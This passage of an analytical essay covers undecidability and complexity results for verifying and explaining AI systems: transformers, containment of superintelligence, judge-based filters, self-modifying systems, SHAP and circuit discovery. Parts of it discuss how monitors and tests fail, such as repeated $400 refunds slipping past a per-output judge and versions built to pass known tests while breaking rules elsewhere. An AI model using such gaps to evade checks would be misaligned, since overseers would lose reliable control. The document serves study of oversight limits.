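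Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle as a text, row by row, and build a transformer that accepts the text exactly when it follows the rules. The transformer first works out the row and column of each tile from its position in the text. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, then retrieves each tile's neighbours. The next tile in the same row is one place further on, and in a row of three tiles, the tile directly below is three places on. A final layer collects any violations. The transformer has four layers and always halts. It checks only the triangle it is given, but determining whether it accepts any text means searching all triangles.

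Logarithmic precision is enough for this construction because the number of bits needed to write down a position grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Fixed precision is not enough, because a transformer with a fixed number of bits per number can distinguish only finitely many positions. Sälzer and colleagues show that if a fixed-precision transformer accepts a long enough text, that text contains a stretch we can delete without changing the output. So if such a transformer accepts any text, it accepts one below a length we can compute, and a program can check whether it does by trying all texts up to that length.

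The theorem about unlimited precision doesn't apply directly to deployed transformers, which represent numbers with a fixed number of bits. It also assumes hardmax attention, in which a position attends only to the best matches. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether it holds for softmax, the graded version that most models use. Their result for a fixed number of bits covers both hardmax and softmax.

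### Loops and memory

Recurrent networks read their input one symbol at a time and update a fixed number of stored values after each one. Bollig gives a proof that no program can decide for every recurrent network whether it accepts at least one input. With unlimited precision, one stored value can hold a whole stack of bits as a number between 0 and 1 in base 4, where the digit 1 represents a 0 bit and the digit 3 represents a 1 bit. Dividing the number by 4 and adding 1/4 or 3/4 puts a bit on top of the stack. Two ReLU units can read the top bit by multiplying the number by 4, subtracting 2, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Two such stacks can act as a Turing machine's tape. A 32-bit number, however, has room for at most 16 bits on this stack.

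A feedforward network gains the same power if it repeatedly receives its own output as its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that networks only four units wide are then Turing-complete.

Language models also generate text in a loop, adding each word piece they produce to the input for the next one. An AI agent adds an outer loop. A program sends the model its instructions and the history so far, carries out the action in the model's output, such as running a command, adds the result to the history, and repeats. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that the agent may not halt even if each call to the model does.

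If an agent can read and write files of any size, the model can act as a Turing machine's fixed table of instructions and the files as its tape. More simply, the agent can write a program and run it. Running the agent on a finite computer doesn't remove the problem, because analyzing a large memory exactly takes far too long.

### Programs that might harm people

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. They call such a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their proof uses the template from the discussion of Rice's theorem:

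```
HaltHarm(T, I):  run T on I
                 harm people
```

This program harms people exactly when T halts on I. A method that could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

The theorem is correct, but it is about all programs and has little to do with intelligence. To apply it to a superintelligent system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate any Turing machine. But a system that can run HaltHarm may not run it. If a system carries out whatever it receives, including HaltHarm, no method can predict for every input whether it will do harm. A system that always refuses to run such programs does no harm by running them, even if it could.

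They also assume that the system's language has an explicit operation that harms people. A monitor could block such an operation when the system tried to use it, without predicting anything. But most harm comes from ordinary operations, such as sending a message, and the hard part for a monitor is to recognise which messages do harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues make two further claims that don't follow from the theorem. They write that a method for predicting harm must simulate the program, but interval analysis proves facts about programs without running them. They also write that a small rate of error remains in the best case, but a sound checker that may answer "unknown" never clears a harmful program.

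"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" rejects restricting programs, because a superintelligent system would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. But some programs in Turing-complete languages can still be proved safe, as the CompCert compiler was proved correct. The paper acknowledges that people use phones every day without proof that a phone won't start a war, and leaves open whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

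### Whether Rice's theorem covers such traits

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties and that intelligence may not be one. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers at once. Speed also matters morally, for example when a self-driving bus has one second to choose between a cliff and a collision. A machine that writes down a secret while it works and then erases it isn't contained, even if its output is harmless.

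Fox concludes that Rice's theorem can't settle whether these traits are decidable. He adds that a non-semantic trait may still be undecidable, and that Rice's theorem does apply if everything we want from a machine concerns only its behaviour.

His point about Rice's theorem is right, but reductions also work for traits that aren't semantic. Let G be a fast program with the trait we want, and consider:

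```
F(x):  run M on w for as many steps as x has symbols
       if M has halted:  do something harmful
       otherwise:  behave like G on x
```

F always answers almost as fast as G, and it is harmless on every input exactly when M runs forever on w. So any definition of a moral or contained machine is undecidable if it allows the small delay and includes F exactly when F is harmless, even if it also requires speed. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues about harm doesn't depend on Rice's theorem either.

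Speed helps if the limit stays fixed as the input grows, because a program can then, in principle, check every case.

### Choosing a design that has a proof

A common objection is that nobody has to judge arbitrary programs, because developers can choose a design for which they have a proof. Fox quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that humanity's task is not to work out how to control a powerful machine that already exists.

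Melo and colleagues call an AI system aligned if a given program, the judge, approves every pair of input and output the system produces. They accept that, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose starting from a finite set of models and operations that developers have proved aligned, and building new systems only by combining these in ways that preserve alignment.

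One simple design is a filter. The model computes an output, and a judge checks it. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to approve. If the model and the judge always halt, the judge approves every output the system returns, regardless of how the model works.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The guarantee also covers only single outputs. If the judge approves any refund up to $500, an agent that pays the same customer $400 ten times passes every check. Each way of combining approved parts needs its own proof.

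For agents, Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the loop to stop. They claim that if a system is guaranteed to halt, other properties such as alignment become decidable too. This is true if the number of possible inputs is also limited, since a program can then try them all, but it is false in general. The tile-checking transformers and F above halt on every input, yet no program can always decide whether they ever do a particular thing. A limit can also be too high to help. Melo and colleagues call 2⁸⁰ steps tractable, but at a billion steps a second that would take about 38 million years.

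In many cases, nobody chooses the program in detail. Training sets the weights of a neural network, and Fox notes that people understand little of what the resulting models do. Developers can still choose the architecture, the limits and the software around the model, and prove properties of them.

### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that a proof about one finite machine isn't enough. A general AI system may change its own code and hardware, so a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration it could reach. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is true of all finite structures.

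He concedes that checking any single finite structure is decidable. The reply therefore matters only if the system can grow without limit. Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular design has the property at every size, for example by showing that each new component preserves it.

He also considers rules that turn every program into a modified program whose behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour. He proves that, for certain rules of this kind, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its modified version both have a given property or both lack it. Whether the two agree is itself a semantic property of the original program, so Rice's theorem applies.

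From this he concludes that no program can predict, for a system already known to be safe, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. The property is halting on every input, and the rule changes the program so that it runs forever on every input except 0. If we know a program has the property, we know the modified version lacks it. Whether the original program had the property is undecidable.

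He is right about other rules. Suppose the property is outputting 0 on input 0, and the rule makes a program finish its work on input 1 before it answers input 0. A program with the property keeps it exactly when it halts on input 1, and no program can decide that in general. But a rule that only changes what a program does on inputs other than 0 preserves the property however often we apply it. So a system that keeps changing can still have a lasting guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem doesn't apply if a system may only make a limited set of modifications.

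He also argues that AI systems can't solve the problem by supervising one another, because a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations, and an equally strong one will need its own supervisor. This assumes that a weak supervisor can observe the system's behavior on only finitely many inputs. A checker that reads a program's text or verifies a proof about it doesn't have this limitation. In Sun's proposal for Linux, for example, a small checker verifies the work of a much larger solver.

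The argument does apply to testing. If a scheme runs finitely many tests at each stage, and we know in advance which ones, we can write a series of versions that pass every test but break the rule on some other input. People rely heavily on tests because nobody can yet read most of what a large neural network does from its weights. Whether a given system passes its tests but breaks the rule elsewhere is, as Gumbau Mezquita says, an empirical question.

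### Accurate and trusted systems

The halting argument discussed earlier, from Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, also applies to harm. Let A be a system that always either answers or abstains, and does no harm while it runs. Let K be a program like Pérez-Acle's W, but without the time limit, that does something harmful exactly when A outputs "harmless" for K. If A never makes a false claim, K is harmless. People who trust A can work out that K is harmless, but A has to abstain. Retraining A to handle K doesn't help, for the same reason that patching H didn't.

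The paper defines a human-level system as one that can solve every case for which a person has a provably correct answer. A system that misses only K is therefore not human-level, even if it does better than people on everything else.

As with Pérez-Acle's checkers, the argument works with a time limit T. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that a certain program doesn't halt within T steps, but A can't assert this unless it runs for almost T steps. The gap remains even if A only has to give roughly correct probabilities. If A must either abstain or give a probability for its answer that is within 0.25 of the true one, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

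K can defeat A only because it contains a copy of A or can call it. The paper suggests that this kind of self-reference may not be implausible for general-purpose systems. An agent supervised by another model could do something similar if it had access to that model, so it makes sense to deny the agent access.

### When a theorem bears on a deployed system

An undecidability theorem rules out a guarantee about a deployed system only if several conditions hold together:

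- There is no fixed limit on the length of its inputs, its memory or its number of steps, or the guarantee has to cover all sizes at once.
- The system actually carries out or checks arbitrary computations, and the behaviour in question depends on their results. Being able to compute anything isn't enough.
- One method has to answer a whole family of questions, such as whether each possible input to the system leads to harm, or whether each of many systems is safe.
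- The method has to give the right answer in advance every time. It may not answer "unknown", rely on a proof from the developers, or block actions while the system runs.

Suppose a shop's agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, and the shop wants to be sure that no customer ever receives more than $500. If the agent runs any code that customers send and bases refunds on the results, no method can predict for every email whether it will lead to a larger refund. A customer could send a program M and ask for $600 if M halts.

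The shop could limit emails to 2,000 characters and the agent to a fixed number of steps. The question would then be decidable, but with 100 possible characters there are about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ emails to check. It is easier to put the $500 limit in the payment software, which can add up what each customer has received and block any payment that would take the total above it. Someone can prove that a few lines of code do this correctly, and the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs.

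Proving that the agent refunds the right customers is harder, because the proof needs an exact definition of who they are. Bollig makes the same point about networks that recognise animals. We probably wouldn't need such a network if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog.

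## The cost of explaining single decisions and circuits

When a model has finitely many possible inputs, every question about its decisions is decidable, but trying all the inputs usually takes far too long. The important question is whether a much faster method exists.

### Four questions about one decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) turn three common requests for an explanation into exact questions. They consider models whose features and output are each 0 or 1. For a given model and input, they ask:

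- Smallest sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k features whose values fix the output, whatever the other features are?
- Smallest change: can we change the output by flipping at most k features?
- Counting completions: if only certain features keep their values, how many ways of filling in the others give the output 1?

The fourth question is about Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution usually known as SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values and the others are random. We start with no features in S and add them one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when we add i, taken over all possible orders:

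φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and n is the total number of features. The factorial factor is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Take a majority vote of three features on the input (1, 1, 0), which gives the output 1. To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, we keep their values and try every value of the others:

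| Features kept | Possible inputs | Outputs | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 110, 111 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 100, 110 | 0, 1 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 010, 110 | 0, 1 | No |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 2 | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 3 | 000, 010, 100, 110 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No |

The first two features are therefore the smallest sufficient reason. The smallest change that alters the output is a single flip, since (0, 1, 0) gives 0. If only feature 1 is fixed, three of the four completions in the table give 1, so v is 3/4.

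The Shapley value of feature 3 is the average change in v when that feature is added, taken over all six orders of the features. If feature 3 comes first, v falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If it comes second, v falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and if it comes last, v stays at 1. Each case covers two orders, so the average is −1/6. Features 1 and 2 each get 1/3. The problem with this calculation is that the number of sets S doubles with every added feature.

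### No model is easiest for every question

Barceló and colleagues compare decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks. A decision diagram tests one feature at a time and branches on the result until it reaches an output. Its branches may rejoin, but no path tests the same feature twice. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. A perceptron adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network is a feedforward network with ReLU units.

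| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In coNP, the "no" answers have short evidence, such as a single input that keeps the chosen features but changes the output. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a set such that, for all completions, a condition holds?", where the set and the completions have polynomial size. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the pieces of evidence for an NP question. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those in NP, and that the hardest in #P are harder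 still.

The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a perceptron because its weights rank the features. The majority vote is a perceptron with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. On (1, 1, 0), features 1 and 2 support the output and feature 3 counts against it. We keep the strongest supporters until the total reaches the threshold even if all the other features take their worst values. Keeping feature 1 guarantees a total of only 1, and keeping features 1 and 2 guarantees 2, so those two features are the smallest sufficient reason. To find the smallest change that reverses the output, we flip the strongest supporters first.

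Decision trees have no such ranking, because how useful a feature is can depend on which others we keep. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1, or if features 2 and 3 both are. On the input (1, 1, 1), feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason. But if we drop features one at a time and start with feature 1, we end up with features 2 and 3. Neither can be dropped, so the method stops at a larger set than necessary. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees.

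Decision diagrams do better at counting. A diagram for the majority vote tests feature 1 and then feature 2, outputs their value if they agree, and otherwise tests feature 3. We can count the inputs that lead to 1 by working backwards. At the test of feature 3, half the inputs lead to 1. If feature 1 was 1, half the inputs at the test of feature 2 lead straight to 1 and the other half go on to feature 3, so 3/4 of them lead to 1. Each test needs only one such calculation.

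For a perceptron, counting means finding how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which we count the selections from a list of numbers that add up to at most a given limit. If the weights are small whole numbers, we can go through the features in turn and record how many combinations give each total. For a majority vote of three, the totals 0, 1, 2 and 3 come up 1, 3, 3 and 1 times, so four of the eight inputs reach the threshold of 2. This method becomes slow if the weights are long numbers, because almost every combination may then have its own total. A fast method can still approximate the count as closely as we like for any perceptron, but under standard assumptions no such method exists for multilayer networks.

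Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about it are computationally easier to answer. By this measure, decision diagrams and perceptrons are both easier to analyse than multilayer networks on several questions and harder on none, but neither is more interpretable than the other overall. They don't claim this is the right definition of interpretability. A perceptron with 10,000 weights is easy for a computer to analyse, but a person might learn little from reading it.

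The classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore also use parameterised complexity, which treats one quantity as small, here the number k of features we may flip. Trying every set of 5 features out of 1,000 takes about 8 × 10¹² runs. Some problems are fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the steep growth in running time depends only on k. For such a problem, a method might take 2ᵏ × n steps, or 32,000 when k is 5 and n is 1,000. For networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming that certain classes of parameterised problems differ.

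### What makes a question easy

Later work has looked for conditions that make hard questions easy. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that compute a score by adding up a separate function of each feature, such as points for income plus points for age. Sufficient reasons and smallest changes are easy to find if we can find the highest and lowest value of each function, because we can then rank the features as in a perceptron. If each feature has only a few possible values, we can try them all. If the features vary continuously, the method still works when the functions are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. It fails when each function is a neural network, because finding the highest value of a neural network is itself hard.

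For some of these models, Shapley values are easy to compute when the output is a score but hard when it is a decision based on that score. If a model outputs the total of three votes, each feature's Shapley value is its value minus its average, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 for the input (1, 1, 0). A majority vote applies a threshold to the total, and the Shapley values become 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. The threshold makes each feature's effect depend on the others, and computing the Shapley values is #P-complete in general. If features have few possible values, rounding the weights makes the problem tractable again, by the same method of recording totals. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the rounded model, which may decide some cases differently from the original.

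Irrelevant features are sometimes easier to find when features are continuous. Suppose a model accepts if 10a + b is at least 5. If a and b must be 0 or 1, b never affects the output. If they can take any value between 0 and 1, b can change the output in borderline cases such as a = 0.45. More generally, if a model adds up a smooth curve for each continuous feature and can give both outputs, every feature whose curve isn't flat affects the output in some case. A program can therefore find the irrelevant features quickly by checking which curves are flat. With discrete features, determining whether a feature is irrelevant is coNP-complete.

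In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) extend the exact calculation of Shapley values to tensor trains. A tensor train computes its output by multiplying a row of matrices, one for each feature, chosen by the feature's value. For the majority vote, the matrices can keep a running count of the votes. If a feature is random, we replace its matrix with the average of its possible matrices, so one pass along the row covers all its values. The matrices can also count the features in S, and the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on that count. If the matrices stay small, the calculation takes polynomial time, and many processors working in parallel can make it much faster. If the matrices can be connected in any pattern instead of a row, the problem is #P-hard.

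Marzouk and colleagues translate other models into tensor trains, including neural networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Their method takes time proportional to Rᵂ times a polynomial in the depth and input size, where W is the network's width and R reflects how many inputs must be active to switch a unit on. If R is 10, a width of 5 gives a factor of 100,000 and a width of 50 gives 10⁵⁰. So a deep network can be easy if it is narrow, but width can make even a network with a single hidden layer hard. Without the restriction on weights, Shapley values are hard to compute even for one sigmoid unit.

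Combining simple models can make them hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. A few decision trees are still manageable, because we can merge them into one tree that runs them in turn. Three trees with 100 endpoints each give a merged tree with at most a million endpoints, but 100 such trees could give 10²⁰⁰. Large ensembles stay hard to explain even when each model has constant size.

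Combining two linear models is enough to make explanation questions hard. One model can accept only selections of numbers that total at least 100, and the other only those that total at most 100. Together, they accept exactly the selections that total 100. Deciding whether any selection from a list has a given total is a standard NP-complete problem.

Marzouk and colleagues count tree ensembles among the models whose Shapley values are easy to compute, but *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves that computing them for tree ensembles is #P-hard. The results probably differ because they concern ensembles with different kinds of output. If an ensemble outputs the sum of its trees' numbers, we can calculate the Shapley values for each tree and add them up. This doesn't work if the output is the winner of a vote.

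It can also help to explain a model's decisions on average instead of one at a time. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) consider sets of features that, when kept fixed while the others are random, leave the output unchanged with at least some probability, such as 70%. For a single decision, keeping more features can lower this probability. In a majority vote on (1, 1, 0), for example, keeping feature 1 gives 75%, but keeping features 1 and 3 gives only 50%. So dropping features one at a time until no single one can be removed may leave a set much larger than necessary.

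When we average over all inputs, keeping another feature never lowers the probability that the decision stays the same. For the majority vote, this probability is 50% with no features kept, 62.5% with one, 75% with two and 100% with all three. Dropping features one at a time therefore produces a set in which every feature is necessary. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. For single decisions by neural networks, the corresponding problem is NP-hard. The polynomial-time result covers only the inputs in the dataset, and it explains the model's average behavior rather than the single decision a bank's customer wants explained.

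### Looking for the smallest circuit

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks look for circuits, parts of a network that are supposed to produce a given behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard this search is for multilayer networks. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it still gives the network's output when we remove all the other neurons, either for one given input or for every input.

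Finding a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for one input. We can check any proposed circuit with a single run, but a network with only 31 neurons has about two billion possible sets of neurons. For all inputs the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because checking one proposed circuit requires showing that it matches the network on every input. Researchers can translate the NP-complete version into a short logical formula for existing solvers, which often work well in practice. Under standard assumptions, the version for all inputs has no comparably short translation.

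The problem doesn't become fixed-parameter tractable even if we limit the number of layers, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit all at once. This result holds only if the width of the network is unlimited, because limiting both depth and width limits the number of neurons, and we can then try every set of neurons.

Approximation doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none can be made accurate to within whatever percentage we choose. They also rule out fast methods that are wrong on only a few inputs or with only a small probability. The percentage result doesn't rule out a fast method that always stays within some large fixed factor of the smallest size, such as ten times.

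These results describe the worst case, and their proofs use networks built for the purpose. A trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't match the network.

Some related questions are easy. To find neurons that respond strongly to pictures of dogs and weakly to other pictures, we only need to run the network on both sets and compare the responses. It is also easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would break it. We list the neurons and remove the first half. If the rest still works, we try removing more, and if it doesn't, we try removing fewer. Each test halves the range, so a million neurons need about 20 tests. We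 end with a working circuit that fails if we remove the next neuron on the list, but it may also contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

Many automatic methods remove one component at a time and leave it out if the network's behaviour on some test inputs stays roughly the same. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are fast because they solve this easier problem. The circuits they find can be larger than necessary, change with the settings, and fail on untested inputs.

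### Circuits with a proof

It is possible to prove that a circuit matches a network on more than a sample of inputs, at least for small networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, put a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. They can prove two kinds of claim:

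- Input robustness: the circuit matches the network on every input within a small distance of some given images.
- Patching robustness: the circuit matches the network on the given images even when the components outside it take other values, namely any that they would take on inputs in a chosen region.

Patching means replacing the values of the components outside the circuit, often with 0 or their average. Critics object that such values may never occur in normal use.

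The researchers tested the method on four small image networks. For the simplest they chose circuits from 31 neurons, and for the others from 8, 48 or 72 filters, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image. They compared it with a version of the same search that only tests a few sample images. Both versions removed components one at a time, and each circuit had to match the network near three images. The table gives averages for input robustness:

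| Network | Components | Time, testing | Time, proving | Size, testing | Size, proving | Tested circuits that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

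All the circuits from the proving version were robust, because it removes a component only when the verifier proves that the rest still matches. Between about half and nine tenths of the fast search's circuits went beyond the tolerance somewhere very close to the images on which it had tested them. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee was the running time, up to about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

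Patching with zeros or average values gave robust circuits in only 33% to 63% of cases. The CIFAR-10 circuits with a proof took about 90 minutes each. They kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so they hardly simplify the network.

Each guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of a few images. In the three classification tasks, the tolerance applies only to the score for the correct class, so the circuit could still give another class a higher score and classify the image differently.

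Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be minimal. In an example close to one of theirs, a network has two inputs, x and y, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, and 0 otherwise. Part 1 computes y, parts 2 and 3 both compute x, parts 4 and 5 both compute whether x and y differ, and part 6 is always 0. Each pair of copies cancels, so the network outputs y.

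| Working circuit | What we can say about it | How it could be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| All six parts | Some part is necessary (part 1, for example) | Remove part 6 |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any single part breaks it | Remove parts 2 and 3 together |
| Parts 2 and 4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Start again from part 1 |
| Part 1 | No working circuit is smaller | It can't be |

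Removing components one at a time can stop at the second row. It always reaches at least the third row if adding a component to a working circuit never breaks it, but that condition doesn't always hold. For example, part 1 works by itself, but adding part 2 breaks it.

Adding components to a working circuit is guaranteed to keep it working if the circuit has to work on all the inputs considered, whatever values the other components take, including combinations of values from different inputs. A circuit that works whatever a component does also works when the component behaves normally, and letting it behave normally is the same as adding it to the circuit. This stricter requirement makes each check slower but the search for a circuit more reliable.

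To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each group. A solver finds the smallest set that meets this condition, and no working circuit can be smaller. In tests on the digit network, some circuits found by removing one component at a time were exactly this size, which proves they were the smallest possible.

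The researchers tried groups of up to three components. With 31 neurons there are 4,991 such groups, but with a million there would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, and each group needs its own call to the verifier. The researchers expect the method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, but current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

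## Explanations simpler than the system they describe

With unlimited computing time, we could find the smallest circuit in any finite network, or the smallest sufficient reason for any decision, by trying every candidate. Even then, most functions would have no short description, and no program could find the shortest description of every function. A short summary of a model could also leave out what someone wants to know.

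### The shortest program

People usually expect an explanation to be simpler than what it explains, and Kolmogorov complexity is one way to measure simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a record of a million coin flips almost certainly requires a program about as long as the record itself.

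The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. We can turn a Python program into a C program for the same function by attaching a Python interpreter written in C. The interpreter may be long, but its length is the same for every function, so the complexities in the two languages never differ by more than a fixed number of bits.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program C could, and that C is 20,000 bits long. Then we could write:

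```
B:   for each string s, shortest first:
         if C(s) > 1,000,000:  output s and halt
```

Only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer, so some strings need a longer program, and B eventually finds such a string and prints it. But B is only C plus two more lines, perhaps 21,000 bits in all, so it can't print a string that needs more than a million bits. This contradiction means C can't exist. The argument also works if C is longer, because we can raise the limit in B, and each extra digit adds only a few bits.

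So no method can always find the shortest exact explanation of a function. We can treat any string as a function that ignores its input and outputs the string. A method that found the shortest program for every function would also find the shortest program for every string, and we could compute the string's complexity by measuring that program's length.

The halting problem prevents us from always identifying the shortest program for a string. Given one program that prints the string, we could run side by side all the programs shorter than it and note each one that also prints the string. Eventually we would have the shortest one, but we couldn't always confirm it, because some shorter programs might still be running and we can't always tell whether they will ever stop.

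We also can't always prove that no short explanation exists. Let V be a sound method, 20,000 bits long, that certifies claims of the form "this string needs a program of more than a million bits". We can change B so that it searches for a string that V certifies and prints it. If V ever certified a string, B would print that string using about 21,000 bits, so the certified claim would be false. V therefore never certifies any string, although all but finitely many strings need a program that long. Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem of this kind in the 1970s. It resembles Pérez-Acle's result that a checker for safe programs always misses a safe program about as long as the checker.

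### What follows from the definition

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to study explanations of AI systems. He treats an explanation as a function that approximates the system's function and is simple enough for people to understand, meaning its complexity is below some threshold. He proves that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the system's by more than a certain constant, the two give different outputs on some input.

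An explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the system it describes must differ from that system on some input. If the two gave the same output on every input, they would be the same function, and a function has only one Kolmogorov complexity. The proof follows from the definition alone, without the constant or any facts about AI.

The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program that computes the system's function. That program may be far shorter than the system. Programs A and B from the first section have the same complexity because they compute the same function. If a network with a billion weights had learned to add two numbers exactly, "it adds them" would be a complete and correct account of its outputs. So a large system may still have a short exact explanation.

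A short explanation may also be hard to understand. The Goldbach program has four lines, and nobody knows whether it halts. This is a problem for Rao's description of Kolmogorov complexity as the minimal mental resources needed to understand a function. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so the shortest program for a function may be far too slow to use.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, which may never occur. Suppose a bank's model applies a simple rule to applicants under 150 years old and looks up a huge table of coin flips for anyone older. The simple rule has much lower complexity than the model, but it gives the same result for every applicant the bank will ever have. Rao claims that an explanation simpler than the system must also have some error on average over the inputs that occur. This example shows that the claim can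 fail when some inputs never occur.

Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. This is correct for complex enough systems if "negligible" means that the explanation is never wrong. If rare mistakes are acceptable, whether the conclusion holds depends on the system. Rao's proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows with the system's complexity, but the bound it relies on is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which doesn't depend on complexity.

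### Counting explanations

Some functions do have no short explanation that is even roughly right, and a count of programs shows that this is true of almost all functions. Take functions that receive 20 bits and output yes or no. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a table of a function's outputs has 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. The number of programs with at most 1,000 bits is

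1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1

and each program computes at most one of the functions. So fewer than one function in 2^1,047,575 has an exact explanation of 1,000 bits or less.

Allowing explanations to make some mistakes doesn't help much. If we choose a function by coin flips, any given explanation agrees with it on about half the inputs. By a standard bound that Rao uses, the probability that it agrees on at least three quarters of them is at most e^(−131,072), or about 2^(−189,000). Even with 2¹⁰⁰¹ explanations, the probability that any of them does this well is below 2^(−188,000).

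Rao goes further and incorrectly claims that an explanation almost as long as the table would still be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. A program can store three quarters of the table and give the more common of the two answers on the rest, which makes it wrong on at most one eighth of the inputs. Rao's proof works only for explanations of up to about 189,000 bits, or 18% of the table.

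A trained network isn't a random choice from this list of functions. If its weights take 10,000 bits, its function has a complexity of at most 10,000 bits plus a constant, since a program can contain the weights and the rules for running the network. Networks also learn from data that contains patterns, some of which may be simple. The counting argument therefore rules out a method that gives every function a short and fairly accurate explanation, but leaves open how many trained networks have one.

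### Explaining a small region

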